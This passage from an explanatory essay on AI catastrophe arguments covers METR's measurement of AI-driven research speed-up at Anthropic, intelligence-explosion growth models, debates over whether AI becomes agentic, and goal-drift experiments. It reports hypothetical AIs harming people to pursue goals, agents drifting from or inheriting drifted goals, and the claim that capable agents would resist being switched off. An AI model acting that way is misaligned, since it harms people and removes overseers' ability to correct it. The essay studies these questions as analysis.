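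Different benchmarks also give very different results for the same systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at 4 months per doubling. Revenue is a useful measure because customers pay for work they want done. But it can grow quickly while people still choose the tasks and check the results, so it is weak evidence of whether AI could do without them.

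The largest gap in the evidence concerns whether skill at AI research will extend to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but argues that this is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next stage, in which an AI that excels at AI research comes to excel at nearly all other intellectual work. They expect it to need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues' model treats that stage as further AI research, so in the model faster research at Anthropic automatically brings superintelligence closer. If Tadepalli is right, the model could be correct about 2027 up to the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, but years too early about the later stages.

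Opponents in the wider debate also tend to disagree about the future rather than the present. In the podcast interviews that *Why They Disagree* analyses, optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disputed present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from failures.

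Forecasters' records are also better in some subjects than in others. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario, which predicted chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and AI agents. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) points out that the scenario's technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. The group's dates for 2027 depend on a political forecast that neither governments nor companies will slow AI down.

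## Anthropic in 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Step 3 of the argument is that AI may go from roughly human level to superintelligence faster than people can adapt. The most likely cause would be the loop Good described, in which AI systems improve AI systems. For decades people could argue about that loop only in theory. In the autumn of 2026 METR, whose time-horizon measurements many forecasters rely on, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI.

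Even if AI speeds up research, the pace may not keep increasing, because improvements also get harder to find. A little algebra shows which effect is stronger.

### The growth model

In a hypothetical case, AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of chips never changes. Software quality is the amount of AI work the same chips can do, so doubling quality doubles the research done each month. Research effort is the total work done so far. The variable r is the number of times quality doubles when total effort doubles.

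To double quality once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the AI systems now get through the work twice as fast. The time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take the following times.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
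|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates. With r = 2, any number of doublings takes at most 41 months in total, so in theory quality becomes infinite in the fourth year. In practice, r would have to fall as software approached the limits of what the chips can do.

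When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. With r = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes twelve months, quality still grows 16-fold in a little over five years. If the first doubling took one month, the same growth would take just over five months. Step 3 could therefore be true even with r below 1, if automation makes research fast enough to begin with.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r from the history of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The best data came from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where each doubling of research effort went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. That number should be raised because better software also makes AI more capable. It should also be lowered because computer vision researchers had more computing power every year, while the model assumes a fixed supply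 of chips. Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They thought there was a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

These estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both a steady slowdown and an explosion. They also usually measure research effort by counting people or publications, which are poor measures of useful work. The record for any one field is short, and computing power grew so steadily alongside the number of researchers that it is hard to separate their effects. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues ran a toy model of Davidson's that put superintelligence about a year away, but only if software progress can sustain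 an explosion without more hardware, which is roughly the condition that r exceeds 1.

The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known critic of the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that good ideas get harder to find, using computer chips as an example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

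The example illustrates diminishing returns, but it doesn't imply a low r. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over those 43 years, which is 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find and still come fast enough for a self-improving system to accelerate. The estimate of 5 shouldn't be applied to AI software, though, because chips are a different technology and chipmakers spent heavily on equipment as well as people.

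Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at games such as chess. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale, because a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the ratio of the players' expected scores. The choice of scale also affects any claim that AI progress is speeding up, including METR's.

### What METR measured

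METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary, says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff did the work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

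METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's best models gained before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

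The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the same pace before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

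METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thought other factors had helped in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues translate this into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at the company saw early signs that this might change.

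Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that material was missing. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

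There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the models for the work. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. However, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The benchmark result is better supported than the 80%, which is an informed guess whose basis the public cannot see.

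Neither number is an estimate of r. METR measured a company where people still chose much of the research and the supply of chips kept growing. Its result gives a rough starting speed for the growth model but doesn't show whether each further doubling would come sooner or later than the last. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence most relevant to that question.

### The threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

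In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but then admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

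In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which it thought the company had plausibly already crossed. METR (2026) had also disputed Anthropic's February report, finding that the report's conclusion lacked adequate support, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

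No estimate this uncertain could distinguish "almost 2" from 1.97, but the difference matters because a company's obligations can depend on which side of 2 it puts itself. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing in early November that it might imminently meet the threshold, and Cotra replied that it seemed to have done so already. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

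### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's output, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

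Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase was worth. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time and that AI did nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model, output then rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa next applied a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

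With computing power held constant, 2.83 times the labour gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times the research. Doubling the research would take about 3.5 times the labour.

The weak point of Kwa's estimate of researchers' speed-up is that it relies on how much code they produce. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls from 2.83 to roughly 2. People may also produce low-value code that they would not have written before. Asking them how much faster they work is no more reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

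Cotra works backwards from METR's result to the researchers' speed-up and gets a much larger number. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Algorithmic progress depends about equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and settles on about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

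The first step of this calculation depends heavily on how much progress comes from algorithms. If they supplied half of the old growth, they would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and labour would have to rise ninefold. If they supplied 90%, they would have to improve only 2.1 times as fast, and labour would have to rise only about 4.5-fold.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some reason to prefer the second case, at least for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. He writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have generally been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study, estimates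 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Cotra's ten may therefore be too high, but even 4.5 would mean that a researcher now does a normal year's work in under three months.

### Slow experiments and scarce chips

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This dependence on compute is the main objection to a software-only explosion, because however fast AI systems think of experiments, the experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips.

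Greenblatt's formula shows how much this could matter. If the chips stay fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies research by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and r has to exceed 1.8 before progress accelerates. Even with r = 2, the four doublings would take 12, 11.6, 11.2 and 10.8 months, which is hardly an explosion. With Epoch's 1.4 for computer vision, each would take about 12% longer than the one before. (Davidson's 1.2 already contains an allowance for fixed computing power, so applying the exponent to it would count the problem twice.)

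The usual reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In a small-scale demonstration of this, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had achieved a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The reply is weaker for experiments that are useful only at the scale of the largest models, because developers tend to use any computing power they save to make those models larger.

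In the real world, the supply of chips also grows. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula increases research by a factor of 1.6 even if labour stays constant. A complete stall is therefore unlikely while that growth lasts. Anthropic lists the pace of chip manufacturing and the expansion of electricity grids among the factors that might stall progress, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

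The need for human judgment is another possible bottleneck. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and people at choosing goals, but it has some evidence that they are closing. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unproductive direction and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly.

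In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two people had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

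Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Experts disagreed widely before the assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some who feared a dramatic acceleration and others who saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view has become difficult to defend, at least at Anthropic.

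### Does uncertainty limit intelligence?

A simulation from November 2026 offers a more general argument about speed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to choose which ideas to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share q of all the ideas are any good, the chance of picking a good one is

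β + (1 − β) × q

Suppose a superintelligence has β = 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has β = 0.1. When half of the ideas are good, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred is good, their chances are 0.90 and 0.11, so it is about eight times as fast. The ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Superior intelligence helps most in fields where most ideas are bad, because choosing well there saves the most tests. But somebody still has to test the good ideas, and intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In the simulations, tests in physical fields took 100 times as long as tests in digital fields. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

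The ceiling of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. Nobody knows the right β for a human scientist, and if an ordinary researcher's were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. The assumption that a test takes the same time whoever designs it is also doubtful. A better scientist may find a quicker experiment that answers the same question, or learn more from each result. And a company with thousands of AI agents can test many ideas at once, as long as the ideas don't depend on one another.

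The argument is most persuasive against the takeoffs it was aimed at, which last from minutes to a couple of weeks and require new physical technology, but step 3 requires much less than that. At nine times the speed, a laboratory research programme that would take people twenty years would take a little over two, and few governments could adapt that quickly. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run can still take weeks.

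### Attempts to slow down

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In a response, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and if most progress comes from algorithms, as Kaplan writes, postponing one large training run leaves most of that progress unaffected. The group's forecasts have moved by years, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it would have to be many times larger to make much difference to step 3.

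In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on model capability that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity captures the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

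Kaplan objects that perplexity doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would push developers to do more of that. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without a change in perplexity, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a strict cap would at most halve the pace of progress. For Anthropic, that would roughly restore the pace of 2024 and early 2025, before the acceleration METR measured.

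## Whether AlphaZero could come to act outside its game: Jebari and Lundborg's objection

AlphaZero became far better than any person at three board games, but it never did anything except play them. Step 4 of the argument requires systems that act as agents with goals, and people could lose control of the world only to agents that act in it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considered the possibility that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" from a powerful enough program, without anyone intending it. Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that this could not happen, and they use AlphaZero as their main example.

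### The argument from desires

Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes a journey easier but doesn't provide a destination. Desiring something here only means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, so a machine can have desires without feelings or consciousness.

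1. Action requires both beliefs and desires.
2. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Looking out of the window can show people that they are wrong about the rain, but not that they are wrong to want it.
3. An agent can therefore gain a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer.
4. A desire confined to one domain, such as a chessboard, cannot produce a desire that reaches beyond it.
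5. So a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent, one that acts in many different kinds of situation, however good it becomes at its task.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. It usually does this by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires.

| System | Its desire | What that desire can produce |
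|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | To signal the air conditioner when the thermometer reaches a set value | Nothing further |
| AlphaZero | To arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position | A desire for a particular move, such as d2 to d3 |
| Rabbit | To satisfy its hunger | A desire to eat the salad it has just noticed |
| Imagined paperclip maker | To maximise the number of paperclips | A desire to stop people from interfering, or even to beat AlphaZero at chess if that would help |

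On this account AlphaZero doesn't want to win chess matches. A program that wanted to win, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it. The thermostat doesn't want a comfortable room either. It turns on the air conditioner when the sun shines on its thermometer, even if the room is cool, and it never closes the blinds.

Jebari and Lundborg's objection depends mostly on the claim that a narrow desire cannot produce a broad one, which is close to being true by definition. If AlphaZero's desire, combined with the right beliefs, could produce a desire for more computers, then it could direct behaviour in many situations and would have been productive all along. The definition doesn't help anyone find out which kind of desire a particular system has. This matters in Jebari and Lundborg's own example of Iron Ore AI, a machine with the desire to produce pig iron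 from iron ore, which knows so little at first that its makers take it for a specialised system. As it learns more, its basic desire stays the same, but it discovers that there is ore under people's homes and makes plans to remove them.

### What the argument rules out

The journal version, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), denies only that a non-general AI agent can spontaneously produce general agency through an "endogenous process", meaning self-improvement. People could still build a general agent on purpose, or without realising it, as in the case of Iron Ore AI. Jebari and Lundborg think it unlikely that people would build one unknowingly, because such a sophisticated machine would hardly result from a mistake, but they don't try to prove it. They also accept that natural selection produced general agents from simpler ones, though very slowly.

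One of Jebari and Lundborg's replies to critics depends heavily on how a system learned. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer guides a character through a maze and earns points when the character saves sheep before a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark concludes that the computer acquires a desire to keep the character alive. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has only learned one high-scoring sequence of moves and would not avoid other predators. That is plausible if the computer practised in only one maze. But if it had practised in thousands of mazes with different predators, it might well avoid an unfamiliar predator, and their reason for denying that it has the desire would no longer hold.

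### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected both to the paper's definition of intelligence and to its account of where desires come from.

Ngo points out that the journal version misquotes Legg and Hutter as measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves *its own* goals, when their definition concerns goals in general. The misquoted definition would make a rock superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock. AlphaZero is not superintelligent under the actual definition, because it can achieve only a few of the many goals that an agent might have. Ngo is right about this, and Bostrom's definition also requires breadth. But Jebari and Lundborg could call AlphaZero "superhuman at chess" instead of superintelligent, and their argument about desires would still reach the same conclusion.

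Ngo's objection about the origin of desires is more damaging. If an agent's desires come only from earlier desires, it is unclear how it got the first one. Ngo answers that training changes the system itself. A program that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up aiming to win, because the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, has changed it. AlphaZero also started with random parameters, so even its narrow aim came from training.

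Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the optimiser is one of the outside influences they allow for. That depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the trained network, they are right that it doesn't broaden its own desires, but this is little comfort, because developers' software alters every network from outside throughout training. If the agent includes the optimiser, the system does change its own desires, and their conclusion is false. The passage they quote from Bostrom is about what might emerge from "powerful search processes", which include training, so they have refuted a narrower claim than the one he made.

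Ngo claims only that general agency might develop if the training environment is complex enough, which doesn't show that AlphaZero itself would ever act outside its game. Training adjusts AlphaZero's network only to improve its predictions about moves and results, so more training at chess should make it better at chess. Language models train on far more varied material than AlphaZero's board games, so AlphaZero's narrowness is poor evidence about them.

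### Services or agents

Even if training can produce general agents, people may not need them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that superhuman ability could come as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. The main example is a translation system, which might use superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Its task ends when it has translated the text, and doesn't require plans about the future. Other services could develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any single system rewriting itself.

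Drexler argues, contrary to a common assumption, that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less likely to exceed that task. If developers optimise a translator for both quality and efficiency, any computing it spends on something else counts against it, so a well-optimised component will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is persuasive for translation, where everything outside the text is a distraction, but less so for running a company, which involves acquiring resources and planning years ahead.

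Drexler concluded that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide. But he expected people to build them unless someone prevented it, because many want to. He also warned that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) described a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and it isn't obvious how separate services for understanding and writing could have shared that work. Companies would also be under pressure to replace people for the sake of efficiency. Once a chief executive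 can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it may give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler thought this pressure would be weak for strategic decisions, because the stakes are high, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice. His answer holds only as long as people can still tell good advice from bad.

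An older proposal would keep people in charge by having AI systems recommend actions but never take them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool and used Google Maps as an example. A tool can make the same calculation as an agent about which action would best achieve some aim, but it displays the result instead of acting on it.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will win this competition. People want a system that takes them to their destination rather than one that only gives good directions. Waiting for human approval also slows a system down, which Gwern considers a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading. "Advanced chess", where people play with computer help, provides a precedent. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans'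 mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, run experiments and look things up. An agent can always do a tool's job by refraining from other actions, so in principle it never has to perform worse. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain, and it compares only performance, while an owner might accept a slower system for a smaller chance of disaster. *Tools want to become agents* adds that restricting a system to planning may not prevent it from becoming an agent, since the best plan it finds may be for its owner to use it as one.

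### Agents as products

By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that work for hours on open-ended tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. In programming, turning tools into agents took little more than adding the last step in Karnofsky's comparison. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* explains that a user of Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex instructs an agent, which directs a model to write code, checks whether the code works and tries again if it doesn't, without the user's involvement.

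Most of the reassurance in Jebari and Lundborg's paper no longer applies, because anyone can give a language model a broad goal by typing a sentence. Whether a chess program could acquire broad desires on its own therefore matters much less. "Make this company more profitable" is a productive desire by their definition, because combined with the right beliefs it can lead to almost any kind of action. Their argument always allowed for goals that come from outside the system. They expected that only people who wanted a general agent would build one, but many companies have turned out to want one.

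Drexler's forecast about value has also done badly, since customers do pay for agents, and one general model now does many jobs that he expected specialised systems to do. His description of how the parts fit together has held up better. The products combine a model with separate tools and checks, and most jobs have an end. Drexler's *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, calls this "responsive agency", meaning that the systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Evolution favoured animals that kept themselves alive, but developers select models for usefulness, so Drexler sees no reason to expect a basic drive to survive. He accepts that models can pick up goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour by imitating human text or through reinforcement learning.

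Drexler says he only has to show that some designs keep capable systems under control, whereas his opponents have to show that every capable system becomes dangerous. That is the right standard for judging whether safe superintelligence is possible. But step 4 is a prediction about what developers will build, and a safe design does not help if they prefer another one.

The part of Jebari and Lundborg's objection that still holds is that getting better at chess or mathematics does not by itself give a system a goal outside the task. A goal has to come from training, a prompt or the surrounding software, and it may not last. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the permanent drives of animals with the narrow, context-dependent goals of AI systems, which do nothing until someone prompts them. Other software can now prompt them too. Willison (2026) quotes the AI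 researcher Andrej Karpathy on "Claws", programs that run on top of agents and add scheduling and "a kind of persistence".

### How long the goals last

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. They told language models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then used news and messages to pressure them to choose low-emission companies instead. They scored drift from 0, with the whole budget in stocks that fit the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that fit the rival goal. Over 30 rounds, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0.

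The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Several adopted the drift or failed to correct it fully, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, the researchers replaced the instruction to maximise profit with one to minimise emissions after 15 rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. These two may not have noticed the change, so their failure to switch doesn't show that they were attached to the old goal. In both tests, what a model pursued depended heavily on the record of earlier actions it was shown. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the ranking may well have changed.

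There is less evidence that models have lasting goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a range of recent models expressed preferences but did not act to satisfy them, though the study left out the most advanced ones. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) let five models choose which goals to pursue. People given the same task gradually explored different goals, while most of the models kept using one solution or performed surprisingly badly.

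Behaviour alone may not show what a system is pursuing, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for attributing goals. Its experiments found that a model crossing a simple grid had a rough internal map of its own position and its destination. The model therefore kept track of a goal during the task, but it may have had none afterwards.

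Step 4 requires no more than that if the tasks are long enough. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that a system able to complete long tasks will tend to behave as if it wants things. One commenter on the post agrees with critics that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to supply them, but doesn't see this as a reason to change position. Both points can be true, because an agent that keeps working towards an assigned result for a month has a goal for that month, wherever the goal came from.

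Developers have a commercial reason to make such goals last longer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift from a goal is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, and proposes training a second agent to detect and correct it. If this worked, agents would be more reliable, but Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder for people to correct.

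## The off-switch game: when a capable machine would let itself be turned off

People may want to stop an agent partway through a task that takes weeks. Step 5 of the argument is that a capable agent whose goals differ from ours would resist. Theorists studied that claim with small mathematical models long before anyone built such an agent.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end, even counting grains of sand. AlphaZero illustrates the idea on a small scale, because the same method would have produced a program that was excellent at losing if DeepMind had reversed the sign of the reward.

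The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions (an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long), and he noted that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a system a particular goal would be easy. It implies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be kind just because it was clever, but it gives no estimate of how likely an unkind one is.

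Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the conclusion of the usual argument for existential risk doesn't follow, because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They think the first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second premise, orthogonality, requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so a machine with general intelligence could presumably do so too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never do so, but then it is unclear how it would escape control. AlphaZero, for example, knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

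The argument can avoid this fault by using "intelligence" only to mean skill at prediction and planning across nearly all domains. A system with that skill could understand people, itself and its own off switch, and it could also reflect on its goals. But the ability to reflect on a goal doesn't guarantee that the system would give it up, and people who reflect at length still end up with very different aims. Müller and Cannon's objection would succeed if reflection led every sufficiently intelligent mind to roughly the same ethics, which is a much stronger claim than that such a mind could reflect.

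Their doubt is stronger as a prediction about the systems people actually build. Bostrom thought that a machine whose goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to make than one that valued human welfare. Language models, which learn from human writing, have made that less obvious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model understood the objection, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if the forbidden plan earned the reward.

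### Why most goals favour staying on

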